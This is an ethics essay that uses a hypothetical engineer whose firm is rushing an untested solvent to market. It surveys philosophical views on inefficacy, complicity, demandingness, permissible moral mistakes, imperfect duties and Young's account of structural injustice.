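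Their third objection is that Kagan has abandoned the idea he set out to defend. If an act is right or wrong because of its consequences, then a drive that happened to trigger no harm cannot have been wrong. Parfit's 1988 draft contains a good answer. Ten miners are trapped by rising water, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and we don't know which. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B, and closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine in either case. We ought to close the third gate, even though we know that closing one of the others would save all ten. Someone who cares only about consequences still has to act on the evidence, and Parfit thought that blame should depend on the evidence too.

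### Slack in the system

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts that thresholds exist but denies that the chance of crossing one is usually anywhere near 1/n. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. Customers always buy between 14,000 and 16,000, and he sells the rest to a neighbour, who burns them in his stove. If customers ever bought more than 18,000 in a month, Richard would print 25,000 for the next. The chance that one customer's purchase will be number 18,001 is close to zero. Kagan's reasoning implies that each customer should expect to cause about one extra shirt to be printed, which is plainly wrong.

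It is a mistake to reason as if we knew nothing about where the threshold lies. Slack in real supply chains, such as meat that goes out of date in a shop and ends up as dog food, absorbs the effect of a single purchase. Budolfson argues that the same is true of electricity, where one household turning off its lights makes no measurable difference at a power station.

A firm may have slack too, such as spare weeks in the schedule or colleagues who can work overtime. If this slack leaves only a 1 in 100,000 chance that Mara's leaving delays the launch, the expected effect of her leaving becomes very small.

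| Chance that Mara's leaving causes the delay | Injuries prevented in expectation, if nobody replaces her | The same, if she is 95% likely to be replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 900 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.00045 |

Even 0.009 is equivalent to about a 1 in 110 chance of preventing one injury, which would justify making a phone call but perhaps not giving up a career. The bottom right figure is equivalent to about 1 in 2,200. Mara's choice looks very different at the two ends of the table, and she can't tell from the philosophy which row she is in. Budolfson stresses that the chance depends less on how many people are involved than on how far they are from the threshold. If the team is already short of people and behind schedule, the true figure could be well above 1 in 900. Mara can learn more about this from the project schedule than from the size of the workforce.

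Budolfson thinks that cooperation is often required in such cases, but that expected consequences fail to explain why. He notes that relying on them has the strange implication that factory farmers could make buying their meat unobjectionable by deliberately raising and wasting more animals, until no shopper's purchase could have any effect. It would be similarly odd if Mara's firm could make its staff innocent by hiring twenty engineers it didn't need, so that no resignation would ever matter.

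In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that slack is no special problem for theories based on consequences. He asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to make a difference. If that is more people than will ever join in, those who would join have no more reason to act together than separately, and a theory is not at fault for implying this. The reply is persuasive where the slack is enormous, but less so at Mara's firm, where one engineer might achieve nothing and thirty might stop the launch.

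### Helping without making a difference

Other philosophers deny that an act has to make a difference to matter. Julia Nefsky argues that people can help to bring something about even when it would have happened without them. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of a woman who votes for Hillary Clinton. If someone points out that her vote almost certainly won't change the result, the woman may say that she was expressing support or doing her duty as a citizen. But Nefsky thinks the woman was right to see her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory.

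In a 2017 paper she argued more precisely that an act helps if it plays a causal part in an outcome and is not superfluous. An act is not superfluous as long as the outcome might still fail to happen because too few people act that way. Another pint helps when the thirsty men's cart is half empty, because they might still go thirsty for lack of water, but once the cart is full it only makes the cart overflow. On this account, Mara's refusal to work on the launch would help delay it if a delay were still a real possibility but might not happen because too few engineers refused.

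Kahn (2023) builds a duty of restraint on this idea in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*. When serious harm is imminent, people should avoid the kind of act that is likely to add up to it, if restraint could help prevent it. She prefers this to a duty modelled on Parfit's principles because she expects many people to ignore their duties and thinks Nefsky's approach protects potential victims better when they do.

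In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that if we do have a reason to act when we can't make a difference, it isn't the one she identifies. The basic worry, as his title suggests, is that it is hard to see the point of Mara's help if as many people will be injured whether or not she helps. The account also establishes only that Mara has a reason to help, which may be very weak, so a critic could accept all of it and still not know whether she had acted wrongly.

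### Taking part

Christopher Kutz gave up looking for an effect from each person's contribution. In *Complicity* (2000), he discussed the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single airman made much difference to how much of the city burned. Kutz held that people are accountable for a harm that a group causes if they intentionally do their part in the group's joint project, whatever difference they make.

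This view fits Mara better than it fits the Sunday driver, who shares no project with other drivers. Mara knowingly and intentionally helps to get the solvent to market. But so does the cook in the staff canteen, if he thinks of himself as part of the company's effort, and it seems harsh to hold him accountable for damaged lungs. Kutz could answer that accountability varies with a person's role and with who is responding to them, so an injured worker might fairly expect more from Mara than from the cook. This makes the view more plausible, but it then relies heavily on differences between roles to explain who is more accountable.

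A deeper objection is that the view loses its connection with the people who get hurt. If Mara's leaving would do nothing for them, her reason to leave seems to concern her own moral record. Kutz's defenders can point to cases where this objection seems wrong. Budolfson, who has no theory of complicity to defend, says that someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the outcome would have been the same without him. The victim can complain about him in particular. Budolfson is much more doubtful about a shopper who buys a factory-farmed chicken, since one purchase may affect neither the farm's revenue nor the number of chickens it raises. Mara's case falls between these two. She is paid to work on the project, but the injured workers may never be able to point to anything she did to them.

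### When the prospects are good enough

Frank Hindriks looks for a middle position between excusing nearly everyone and requiring nearly everyone to contribute. On his "prospect account", a person ought to help bring about an outcome when three conditions hold:

- Her act would raise the probability of the outcome by enough.
- The outcome is likely enough overall.
- She has adequate reason to believe both of these things.

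What counts as a high enough chance of success depends on how much is at stake and how much a person would have to give up to act. After an hour of searching a shopping centre, people may stop looking for a lost teddy bear, but it would be outrageous to stop looking for a lost child, even if the chance of success were the same.

The overall likelihood depends on what others are willing to do. Suppose three hikers meet a fourth who is dying of thirst and will live only if all three give her their water. If one refuses and nobody can change his mind, Hindriks thinks the other two may keep their water, because it could not save her. The one who refuses still has a duty to give his, since the others would contribute if he did. But if the others could persuade him, they ought to try. Hindriks concludes that when too few people are willing to contribute, a person may have a duty to recruit more,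 even if she does not yet have a duty to contribute herself.

Sinnott-Armstrong thought that drivers need not give up their Sunday drives but should press governments to act. Hindriks objects that one campaigner has no more control over a government than one driver has over the climate, so if a lack of control excuses people from giving up their drives, it also excuses them from campaigning. He himself can treat the two differently because he considers the chance of success instead of control. A government that is already considering a ban, for example, may be easy to influence.

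For Mara, this shifts the focus from resigning to talking to her colleagues. Resigning alone may be unlikely to change anything, but if forty worried engineers refused to approve the launch without longer tests, the firm might have to listen. If she has good reason to think some of her colleagues are worried too, Hindriks's account could require her to approach them.

The account's weakness is that people can escape a duty by being stubborn. If all 300 engineers are firmly unwilling to act, no one of them could secure a delay by changing her mind, so none has a duty to try. Hindriks says that other people's unwillingness is one of the facts that determine what a person ought to do, not a justification for her inaction. That is reasonable when one willing person faces 299 unwilling ones, but much less so when the unwilling people all cite one another. The account also leaves "enough" to judgment,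 so two fair-minded critics could apply it to Mara and disagree.

### "Someone else would do it"

The replacement argument can support the premise that Mara makes nothing worse, but it differs from the argument about slack. With slack, the firm could leave her post empty and still meet its date. The replacement argument is that the post matters but someone else will fill it. People who work for AI companies often defend their jobs with this argument.

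Sometimes the evidence supports the argument. If Mara does routine work, the firm has many applications from equally competent people, and the last three engineers who left were replaced within a fortnight, then she is probably right that her leaving would not delay the solvent. She can check this claim about the labour market by finding out how long similar posts have stayed empty and whether the schedule slipped.

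The claim that Mara's contribution changes nothing fails if her skill is scarce. If only four people at the firm understand how the vapour behaves, training a fifth could take six months, which might be the delay the workers need. It also matters whether her replacement would be her equal. A more careless engineer might make the solvent more dangerous, which would be a reason for Mara to stay, while one who insisted on more tests would be a reason for her to go.

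Replacing Mara doesn't undo the effect her leaving has on other people. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance that her resignation letter would lead enough colleagues to refuse to approve the launch, and that this would prevent the same 900 injuries. The letter would then prevent an additional 1.8 injuries in expectation, more than in any cell of the table. The 1 in 500 chance is invented, but it shows why the expected effect of leaving silently may need to be calculated differently from that of leaving with an explanation.

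The argument also fails when many people rely on it at once. A firm that can easily replace one engineer may find only twenty qualified candidates if sixty resign, so forty posts stay empty. Each of the sixty can be right that the firm would replace them if they alone resigned, even though it could not replace them all. This doesn't refute Mara if she is deciding alone and nobody else is going to resign, because she then has to take the others' choices as given. But it gives her a reason to find out whether they would resign with her.

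The managers can be criticised more sharply for claiming that their rivals would not slow down, because they help to make that claim true. In Parfit's 1988 draft, two men shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, so neither man makes him die any earlier. But if they had agreed beforehand to shoot, and neither would have done so without the other's agreement, each acted wrongly when he agreed, because he made it likely that the other would fire. A manager who announces that her firm will launch on time whatever happens gives the other two firms their reason to hurry. She could instead offer to delay if they do, an offer Mara cannot make on the firm's behalf.

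Even if an equally good colleague would replace Mara on Monday, the replacement argument would be a justification rather than an excuse, and it can justify only some acts. A hired killer cannot defend himself by saying that someone else would have done the killing. Nor could Mara use the argument to defend falsely certifying that the tests were complete, because she would be lying even if her replacement would have told the same lie. The argument works best when the only possible objection to an act is its results, which is true of much of an engineer's ordinary work.

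Bernard Williams thought that judging an act only by its results leaves something out. In 1973 he described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who can get a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such work, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. If only results matter, George should obviously take it. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George as a mere channel for good and bad results, when each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. He did not insist that the answer itself was wrong.

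Parfit made a related point, even while defending the view that only consequences matter. If two gunmen each knew that the other would fire, and they had not colluded, he thought we should ask why they fired. They might have been obeying orders, or trying to spare each other the responsibility, and some motives would deserve blame. Mara's friend can similarly ask her why she does her work if it makes no difference to the outcome. The salary is a respectable reason for doing most jobs, but it may seem less so to Mara once she has given it as her reason for doing this one.

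### How large a fault

Critics can fairly say very different things to Mara depending on which view they accept. If the inefficacy argument succeeds, because the firm has plenty of slack or could readily replace her, the injuries give nobody grounds to accuse her of wrongdoing. Her friend could still say, as Sinnott-Armstrong would allow, that leaving would be better.

On Kagan's view, her fault is as large as the risk she chose not to reduce. It would be serious if that risk were one expected injury and slight if it were 0.00045 expected injuries. A critic should therefore not accuse her of injuring 900 people, and should have some idea of the odds before accusing her of a serious fault. Kagan says that his theory "condemns" acts with bad expected results, but he leaves open whether it forbids them.

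Kutz's view, like Parfit's in 1984, lets a critic connect Mara with all the injuries. Having 299 colleagues does not reduce her part to one three-hundredth of a wrong, just as each torturer was as guilty after the reorganisation as before it. Only this kind of view allows someone who makes no difference to share in a large fault, and it needs the most support from the details of her role.

Nefsky's account supports the milder complaint that Mara ignored a reason to help when a delay was still possible. On Hindriks's account, she may be at fault for never asking the engineers around her whether they were worried too, even though she may have done nothing wrong by staying at her desk.

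## How much can be demanded of one person

Mara may agree that she has a reason to act and still object that acting would require too much sacrifice. Philosophers call this the demandingness objection, which holds that a moral view is mistaken if it requires too much of people. It is usually raised against consequentialism, the view that we must always do whatever has the best results, however much we lose by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives the example of an evening spent watching television. On a consequentialist view, this is wrong if you could do more good at a food bank, and going to the food bank is wrong if you could do even more good delivering medical aid in Africa.

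The objection might help Mara as follows:

1. If a certain moral view is right, she must speak out publicly against the launch.
2. Speaking out would cost her years of income.
3. Morality does not require her to give up so much for this purpose.
4. So the view is mistaken.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. How plausible it is depends on what Mara would have to do and how much good that would do.

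### What three refusals would cost

Suppose Mara could resign quietly, tell a newspaper that the vapour tests are incomplete, or keep her job but refuse to write the safety leaflet for customers. Resigning would cost her six months' pay while she looked for work. Going to the newspaper would cost her five years' pay, because other firms would be wary of hiring her. Refusing to write the leaflet would cost her a bonus worth one month's pay.

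A delay would again prevent 900 injuries. Quiet resignation would prevent 0.05 injuries in expectation, the higher of the two earlier figures that account for her being replaced. Suppose the newspaper story has a 1 in 100 chance of delaying the launch and refusing the leaflet has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Suppose also that an injury is as bad for a worker as losing ten years' pay. All these figures are invented, and the last is the most open to dispute.

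| Mara's option | Cost to her, in months of pay | Injuries prevented in expectation | Benefit to workers, in months of pay | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resign quietly | 6 | 0.05 | 6 | 1 |
| Tell a newspaper | 60 | 9 | 1,080 | 18 |
| Refuse to write the leaflet | 1 | 0.9 | 108 | 108 |

On these figures, Mara's quiet resignation helps the workers no more than it harms her. Going to the newspaper does the most good, but it requires a sacrifice many people would refuse to make. Refusing to write the leaflet requires so little that the demandingness objection hardly applies. Mara can therefore more easily answer a critic who tells her to quit than one who asks why she agreed to write the leaflet.

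### Accepting the demand

Some philosophers reject the third premise. In 1972 Peter Singer argued that if you ought to ruin your clothes to save a child from drowning in a pond, you ought also to give money to save people from famine. *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?* (Arneson 2004) examines his principle that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The principle doesn't require Mara to resign quietly, since she would lose about as much as the workers would gain. It probably does require her to go to the newspaper, because five years' pay is not comparable in moral importance to the health of nine people's lungs.

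Singer's pond example is a good argument for refusing to write the leaflet but a weaker one for ending a career. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the passer-by loses only some clean clothes. To show that we must make very large sacrifices, Singer would need a case in which we clearly had to give up something like both legs to save a child, and most people don't think we would have to.

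Robert Goodin defends strong demands by warning that if we fit morality to what people are prepared to do, we will excuse bad behaviour because it is common. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Oughts and Cans*, shares the worry but thinks that a morality meant to guide action must allow for what we can reasonably expect of ordinary people. Both points seem right. Few engineers would risk their careers, which is some evidence of how hard it is to do so, but the fact that few of them bother to read the test report is no evidence that reading it is hard.

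### Giving Mara's own interests extra weight

Samuel Scheffler proposed in 1982 that people may give their own interests more weight than other people's, up to some limit. If Mara may give her own losses ten times the weight of other people's gains, she has to act only when others would gain more than ten times what she would lose. She could then keep her job, but she would have to go to the newspaper and refuse the leaflet.

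Other philosophers let the weight grow with the size of the sacrifice. In an illustration from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you may avoid a headache unless other people would gain at least five times as much, but you may keep your legs unless they would gain twenty or thirty times as much. If losing a career belongs near the top of that range, Mara may stay away from the newspaper, because a ratio of 18 is too low. She must still refuse the leaflet. Past sacrifices may count too. If she lost her last job for reporting a chemical leak, she has a better claim to keep this one.

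But setting a fixed limit on what morality can require would be a mistake. York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, imagines villagers who take turns keeping watch at night. A guard who sees attackers must blow a horn, which will draw them towards her. She can't object that this is too dangerous, because she agreed to take the risk in return for others taking it while she slept. York concludes that whether a cost is too great depends on the reasons for bearing it. An engineer whom the firm pays to stop unsafe launches is in much the same position as the guard. Mara has made no such agreement, unless her profession's code of conduct amounts to one.

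Her critics may reply that they are asking her only to stop contributing to harm, not to help anybody. Hardship is usually a weaker objection to that kind of demand. For example, a person may refuse to donate a kidney to a stranger, but may not steal one from a stranger even to save their own life.

Some philosophers think that avoiding a loss to yourself never justifies harming an innocent person. Kagan asked why a loss that can outweigh one duty should have no weight against another. One answer is that it does have weight, but duties not to harm are much stronger. Suppose it is wrong to kill an innocent person unless this saves at least 100 others, and that your permission to save your own life is as strong as a duty to save ten people. Saving yourself could then never be enough on its own to justify the killing, though it might make the difference if the killing also saved 95 others.

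Lichtenberg observes that duties not to harm used to seem easy to keep, because most people can avoid killing and robbing without much trouble. It is much harder to avoid contributing to harm through what we buy, burn and wear. If all such contributions were as strictly forbidden as robbery, almost nobody could live an ordinary life. So what a person would have to give up must count for something against a duty to avoid small contributions, though probably less than it counts against a duty to help. Mara would contribute to the harm by writing a reassuring leaflet, whereas going to the newspaper would mostly be a way of helping. She can therefore cite what she would lose more convincingly to explain keeping quiet than to explain writing the leaflet.

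### Other people's shares

Mara might accept that she owes something but resent having to make up for 299 colleagues who do nothing. The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks this unfairness is the real problem, and that the general complaint about excessive demands does little more than affirm the status quo. Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, quotes Murphy's central thought: "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share." A fair share is what a person would have to do if everyone else did what they should.

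Under Murphy's "compliance condition", a principle of beneficence must never demand a greater sacrifice of one person when others fail to comply than it would if everyone complied. If all 300 engineers did their part, each might only have to sign a letter asking for longer tests, since the firm could hardly dismiss all of them. Mara's share would be an hour's work and some awkwardness, so she would not owe five years' pay just because nobody else signed.

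The condition has a very unattractive consequence, which Horton (2011) illustrates in *Fairness and Fair Shares* with two passers-by, Jane and John, who find two children drowning. Each ought to save one, at a small cost, but John refuses. Murphy accepts that Jane need not save the second child. *Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, replies that people in desperate need should not have to suffer for other people's failings either, and that they would suffer far more without help than we would by helping.

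Horton keeps the idea of fair shares but makes it less rigid. He thinks it is unfair to ask Jane to do John's part even if we would ask the same of anyone in her place, just as a prison warden who breaks his promises to all the prisoners treats each of them unfairly. But the more extra a person has to do, the stronger their complaint about unfairness, and Jane's complaint is trivial compared with a child's life. On this view, Mara should be willing to write to the directors alone if her colleagues refuse to sign, but the unfairness becomes a serious objection once she has to risk her career for their share as well.

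Murphy's condition also applies only to beneficence. It doesn't permit a factory to dump poison in a river just because a neighbouring factory does. To the extent that Mara's own work harms people, her colleagues' inaction doesn't reduce what she owes.

### Wrong without blame

Arneson suggests keeping the demand and limiting the blame. On his view, an act is wrong if it falls short of the best we could have done, but someone who does it may not deserve blame if doing better would have been exceptionally hard. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit had called a related idea "blameless wrongdoing". In his example, Clare gives her own child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. A consequentialist must say that she acts wrongly. But she acts out of love, and it would be wrong for her to make herself lose that love, so Parfit thought she might not deserve blame. Mara could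 say something similar if she keeps quiet because she has two children to support.

People who press the demandingness objection usually want to know that they may decline a sacrifice, and Arneson tells them only that nobody should blame them for declining it. Separating wrongness from blame also raises the question of what "wrong" then means. *Obligations of Feeling* discusses John Stuart Mill's claim that we don't call an act wrong unless we think the person deserves some punishment for it, if only "the reproaches of his own conscience". Ordinary excuses already separate wrongness from blame, as in the case of the nurse with the mislabelled vial. But those excuses cover unusual situations, while Arneson's would cover nearly all of us nearly all the time, and a standard that nobody deserves blame for missing looks more like an ideal than a duty.

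### Better and worse

Alastair Norcross goes further and rejects the distinction between right and wrong. On his scalar view, acts are only better or worse than the alternatives. None is required, so morality cannot be too demanding. Mara's critic could tell her that going to the newspaper would be best, refusing the leaflet next best, and quiet resignation no better than doing nothing.

But if Mara asked whether she had to do any of these things, the critic would have no answer. Falsely certifying that the tests were complete would also be only a very bad option on the same scale, though most people would say she must not do it. *Degrees and Demands*, an essay on Norcross's book, concludes that morality does make demands, but sometimes in degrees.

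Brian McElwee keeps both the ranking and the requirements. In *Demandingness objections in ethics*, he argues that the demandingness objection mainly concerns what a theory requires, not how it ranks actions. A theory can therefore rank going to the newspaper first without requiring Mara to do it. In *Impartial reasons, moral demands*, he defends a framework in which all our reasons are impartial but morality does not demand too much. This suits a critic better than Norcross's view because it lets her tell Mara that she must not falsify the tests, and that going to the newspaper would be good of her but is not required.

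### Bad but not wrong

There may be things that Mara should do but doesn't have to, which fall between what she must do and what would merely be good of her. Harman (2016), in *Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes*, describes Amanda, a philosophy professor whose two-year-old will wake her early. A student emails her at eleven at night with a draft of a paper that is due at noon the next day. If he fails the course, he will lose his scholarship and have to leave university. Amanda has already commented on two earlier drafts. Harman thinks she should spend half an hour on this one too, although she has no obligation to.

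If Amanda goes to bed, she makes what Harman calls a moral mistake. She ought not to do this, all things considered, and the reasons that settle the matter are moral. But she does nothing wrong. Harman argues that commenting is supererogatory, that Amanda ought to do it all things considered, and that only moral reasons favour it. If all three claims can be true together, some moral mistakes are permissible.

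Declining a sacrifice is not always a mistake. In another of Harman's cases, Brenda has worked for years towards her dream job and learns that an acquaintance with a family to support has also applied. Withdrawing would be generous, but Harman thinks Brenda shouldn't. Mara's quiet resignation is more like Brenda's withdrawal, because Mara would lose a great deal and others would gain no more than she lost. Spending half an hour helping the tester rewrite his warning, so that the manager couldn't overlook it, is more like commenting on the draft.

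Harman doesn't limit such mistakes to failures to help. In one example, Cara has promised to meet an anxious traveller at the airport, but her car breaks down and getting it repaired in time would cost an extra $100. She is permitted to let him make his own way home, but she should still fetch him because she promised. So the category may apply to Mara even if her reasons come from a duty not to harm people.

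Some permissible acts are worse than a missed chance to do good. Philosophers call an act suberogatory if it is bad but not wrong. Harman's examples include taking the best seat on a train when this separates a couple, and demanding immediate repayment from a friend who is short of money when you don't need the money yourself. She believes in the category but accepts that it is controversial. The couple may resent the passenger for treating them badly, but not for wronging them. Amanda's student has no grounds for resentment, because Amanda only failed to do something good. He could still correctly say that she didn't do what she ought to have done, which is why Harman calls her criticisable but not blameworthy. If writing the leaflet isn't wrong, it is more like taking the seat than going to bed, because Mara would be making other people's situation worse for the sake of a bonus.

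A reader can fairly ask why Amanda's tiredness is enough to make going to bed permissible but not enough to make it the right choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that views of this kind can look ad hoc, because they weigh the same reasons twice to reach two verdicts. They also imply that Amanda would be acting against the balance of her reasons by going to bed, though many people would say she could reasonably do either. Harman can reply that people often tell each other "you ought to do it, though you don't have to", and seem to understand what they mean.

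Gregory Trianosky found further evidence in the excuses people make. According to Zheng, he noticed that people who decline to do more than their duty often say "I gave last week" or "I'm too tired", and may still feel embarrassed. If nobody could criticise them, they would have nothing to excuse. Trianosky thought they were trying not to seem callous or frivolous, whereas Zheng suspects they would make excuses even if everyone knew they were neither. Some of these excuses are probably just politeness, since people also make them when declining a second slice of cake. But Mara's "it isn't my decision" sounds more like an answer to a criticism she already feels.

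Other philosophers describe these failings by separating blame from wrongdoing. Gregory Mellema thinks some of them are blameworthy but not wrong. In his main example, as Schönherr retells it, a man in a restaurant mocks the disability of Jason's wife, and Jason is tempted to empty a bowl of cold noodle soup into the man's lap. Mellema thinks holding back would be more than duty requires, so Jason does nothing wrong by pouring the soup. But Mellema also thinks Jason deserves blame, because he could have resisted and knew what would happen. Schönherr thinks pouring the soup is simply wrong. If so, the example doesn't show that someone can deserve blame without doing wrong.

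Cohen takes the opposite view, that some failures of this kind, such as not adopting an orphaned child, are wrong but not blameworthy. If Mara does nothing to help the tester, Mellema's approach might let a friend blame her without showing that she had broken a duty. On Cohen's view, the friend would have to show that she had broken a duty, but not blame her for it. Harman's description seems more natural than either for such a small failing. Harman would let the friend say that Mara should have helped, without accusing her of wrongdoing or blaming her.

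### Duties with latitude

Some of what Mara could do for the workers seems to fall under an imperfect duty, which requires a person to pursue an end but leaves some choice about when, how and how much. Thomas Hill gave the form of such a duty as "Sometimes, to some extent, one ought to x", whereas a perfect duty requires us always or never to do something. If engineers have an imperfect duty to look out for the people who use their products, Mara doesn't break it by missing one meeting about the vapour tests, because a conscientious engineer misses some meetings too. If she misses all twelve meetings in a year, she has probably never adopted that end.

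A critic who can fault only a pattern of failures may have to wait until the solvent is on sale. Zheng sees no reason to wait, since commenting on single failures might stop the pattern from forming. A single failure can also be revealing. Defenders of imperfect duties, including Noggle, argue that someone who won't help even when helping requires almost no sacrifice hasn't really adopted other people's good as an end. Mara can explain missing a meeting more easily than refusing to forward the tester's report to the manager.

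The philosopher Andrew Schroeder proposes that imperfect duties belong to groups, which would explain why no particular member has to act on a particular occasion. On this view, the engineers together might have a duty to make sure somebody warns the manager. Each can then reasonably hope somebody else will do it, so the manager may never get a warning.

Allen Buchanan proposes making vague duties definite. He thinks ethical reasoning alone cannot determine exactly how much each person owes, because there is no exact amount to discover. People have to "perfect" an imperfect duty together by settling who must do what, for whom and when, and by making sure they do it. This makes it harder to do too little and prevents gaps and duplicated effort. Buchanan adds that if businesses fail to organise themselves this way to deal with an urgent social problem, the government may decide how they will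 contribute.

The three firms could agree, for example, that none of them will sell a solvent without a ninety-day inhalation study, and that no engineer will approve a launch without seeing the results. A single approval without the study would then be a clear breach, and critics could blame the engineer for it without assessing her whole career. The rule would also weaken the replacement argument, because it would apply to Mara's replacement too. But it would require cooperation, which the race has made difficult, and a badly chosen rule could let engineers stop thinking once they had complied.

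Avery Kolers argues that a call for solidarity can also create a definite duty. If a union calls a strike or a campaign calls a boycott, he thinks we have a perfect duty to join, because we must never treat other people inequitably. If the workers who would use the solvent asked the firms' engineers not to approve it, Mara could no longer say that she was free to choose some other way of caring about safety.

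But Mara may hear many such calls. Kolers accepts that each victim of injustice can have a fully justified claim on us even though all their claims together would be too much for any one person. He thinks we must answer as many as we can without endangering our own flourishing and autonomy. Zheng points out that this brings back much of the original vagueness. When Mara gets a definite request, she knows exactly what she would be refusing, but not how many requests she is entitled to refuse.

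### What the objection limits

In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel (2007) denies that the size of a sacrifice can explain why morality doesn't require it. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless he gives her the other. Defenders of the objection say that requiring Joe to give it is too demanding. But Sally could complain that she would lose far more under a morality that lets him keep it. We can dismiss her complaint only if we already believe that the losses morality requires people to bear matter more than the losses it allows them to suffer. The workers could make the same complaint about a morality that allowed all 300 engineers to do nothing.

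The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a duty is demanding only for the person who has it, so Sally's loss is irrelevant to whether Joe's duty is demanding. This settles how to use the word "demanding", but it doesn't show that Joe's loss should take priority over Sally's. Mara needs another reason why she may put her salary first. Scheffler would say that each of us naturally cares most about our own life, and that morality should reflect this.

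*Care and demandingness*, an essay from the blog Hands and Cities, raises a more general doubt about whether morality's demands must be limited. People don't normally reject a factual claim, or advice about their own interests, just because it would be hard to live with. A patient doesn't conclude that a diagnosis is false because the treatment is exhausting. If morality is continuous with caring about things in general, we have little reason to expect that its demands will always be small.

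Even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that Mara is not required to go to the newspaper. On most accounts, she then can't be blamed for staying away, though Mellema would disagree. The objection leaves open whether others may say she ought to go. Lichtenberg has often asked her students about Singer's passer-by. They agree at once that he ought to save the child and would be a jerk if he didn't, and they also agree that leaving the child would be wrong. But they are often more reluctant to say he has a duty, perhaps because they think of duties as things the state may force people to do. Lichtenberg thinks "you ought to" is generally weaker than "morality requires you to".

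If helping would require a great enough sacrifice, it seems wrong to criticise someone at all for not helping. Schönherr imagines a woman who could save two children from a shark tank only by jumping in, with little chance of surviving. Nobody should criticise her for staying out. He contrasts her with Jonas, an urban gardener whose neighbours copy what he plants. Jonas could grow yuca and help popularise a food now eaten mainly by marginalised minorities, but he plants cauliflower because he likes it slightly better. Schönherr thinks we may criticise Jonas, but not blame him.

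Going to the newspaper is less dangerous than jumping into the shark tank, but it would require a large enough sacrifice from Mara that a friend should hesitate before criticising her for not doing it. Helping the tester rewrite his warning would take her only half an hour, so she can't explain her failure to help by saying that morality is too demanding.

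## Responsibility for changing a harmful system

If Mara helps the tester rewrite his warning, one manager may read it, but the three firms will keep racing. Someone would have to change the conditions that reward hurrying, and it isn't obvious whose job that is. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that the responsibility belongs to everyone whose actions help keep such a system going, including people who have done nothing blameworthy. She developed the argument in *Responsibility for Justice*, which was unfinished when she died in 2006 and was published in 2011.

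### Harm without a wrongdoer

The main example in Young's book is Sandy, an invented single mother on a low wage. She is about to lose her flat to redevelopment, she can't afford another near her job, and public transport is too poor for her to live further out. The developer, the landlord, the employer and the city's officials all act lawfully and mean her no harm, but she may end up homeless. Young called this structural injustice. It exists when social processes put large groups of people under constant threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while benefiting others.

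Sandy could have trained for a better job before she had children. Young thought this hardly mattered, because the question is whether anyone should be so exposed to homelessness. Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, object that Sandy's trouble is largely due to bad decisions by politicians, who choose how much to spend on social housing and whether investors may keep homes empty. This is probably true of many real cities. But blaming the politicians wouldn't settle what everyone else in the city should do, which was Young's main question.

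Her other example is the clothing trade. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through a US importer. The importer passed the orders to a Philippine exporter, which hired a contractor, which used many small factories. Some of the sewing was done in people's homes. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Garment workers typically worked 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons, and their wages often came to less than 6% of the retail price. Factory owners said that competitors would undercut them if they paid more, and governments of poor countries said that investors would go elsewhere. The managers of the three solvent firms defend themselves in the same way, and the defence is partly true in both trades.

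### Liability and social connection

Under what Young called the liability model, we hold someone responsible for a harm by showing that she caused it, acted voluntarily and knew enough about what she was doing. We may then blame her, punish her or make her pay compensation. Young still wanted to apply this model to factory managers who put output above their workers' health, so she would presumably have applied it to some of the managers at Mara's firm. Under her social connection model, the rest of us are responsible for helping to remedy an injustice because we contribute to the processes behind it, even if nobody can trace a particular injury to anything we did.

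The liability model separates the guilty from everyone else, as a court does when it convicts a thief. Young thought this misleading when thousands of people sustain a harmful system. Managers who hire thugs to beat garment workers are guilty of crimes, and so are the thugs, but their guilt doesn't absolve the brands that sell the clothes or the people who wear them.

The liability model also treats a wrong as a departure from normal, acceptable conduct, whereas the social connection model lets us question whether the normal conduct is acceptable. Clothing brands normally focus more on advertising than on safety in their factories. It may be normal in Mara's industry to launch a solvent after two weeks of tests on rats. An engineer who follows that custom breaks no rule, but the custom itself may put people at risk.

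The two models also differ in whether they focus on the past or the future. A robbery or an oil spill is over before anyone assigns blame for it, so the liability model is mainly backward-looking and aims to punish or compensate. Sweatshops, by contrast, are ongoing, and Young noted that campaigners rarely ask for a factory to close, because two more would probably open elsewhere. She wanted responsibility for structural injustice to be mostly forward-looking, a responsibility to change what happens in the future.

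Young also held that people share this responsibility. Each person bears part of it personally, but nobody can measure the parts. She concluded that they can fulfil it only by acting together, since one shopper's boycott won't improve conditions in a factory. Victims share it too, because they know most about the conditions and have the strongest interest in changing them. Young meant that they should have a leading part in reform, not that they are to blame, and that outsiders should support them where employers or governments stop them organising.

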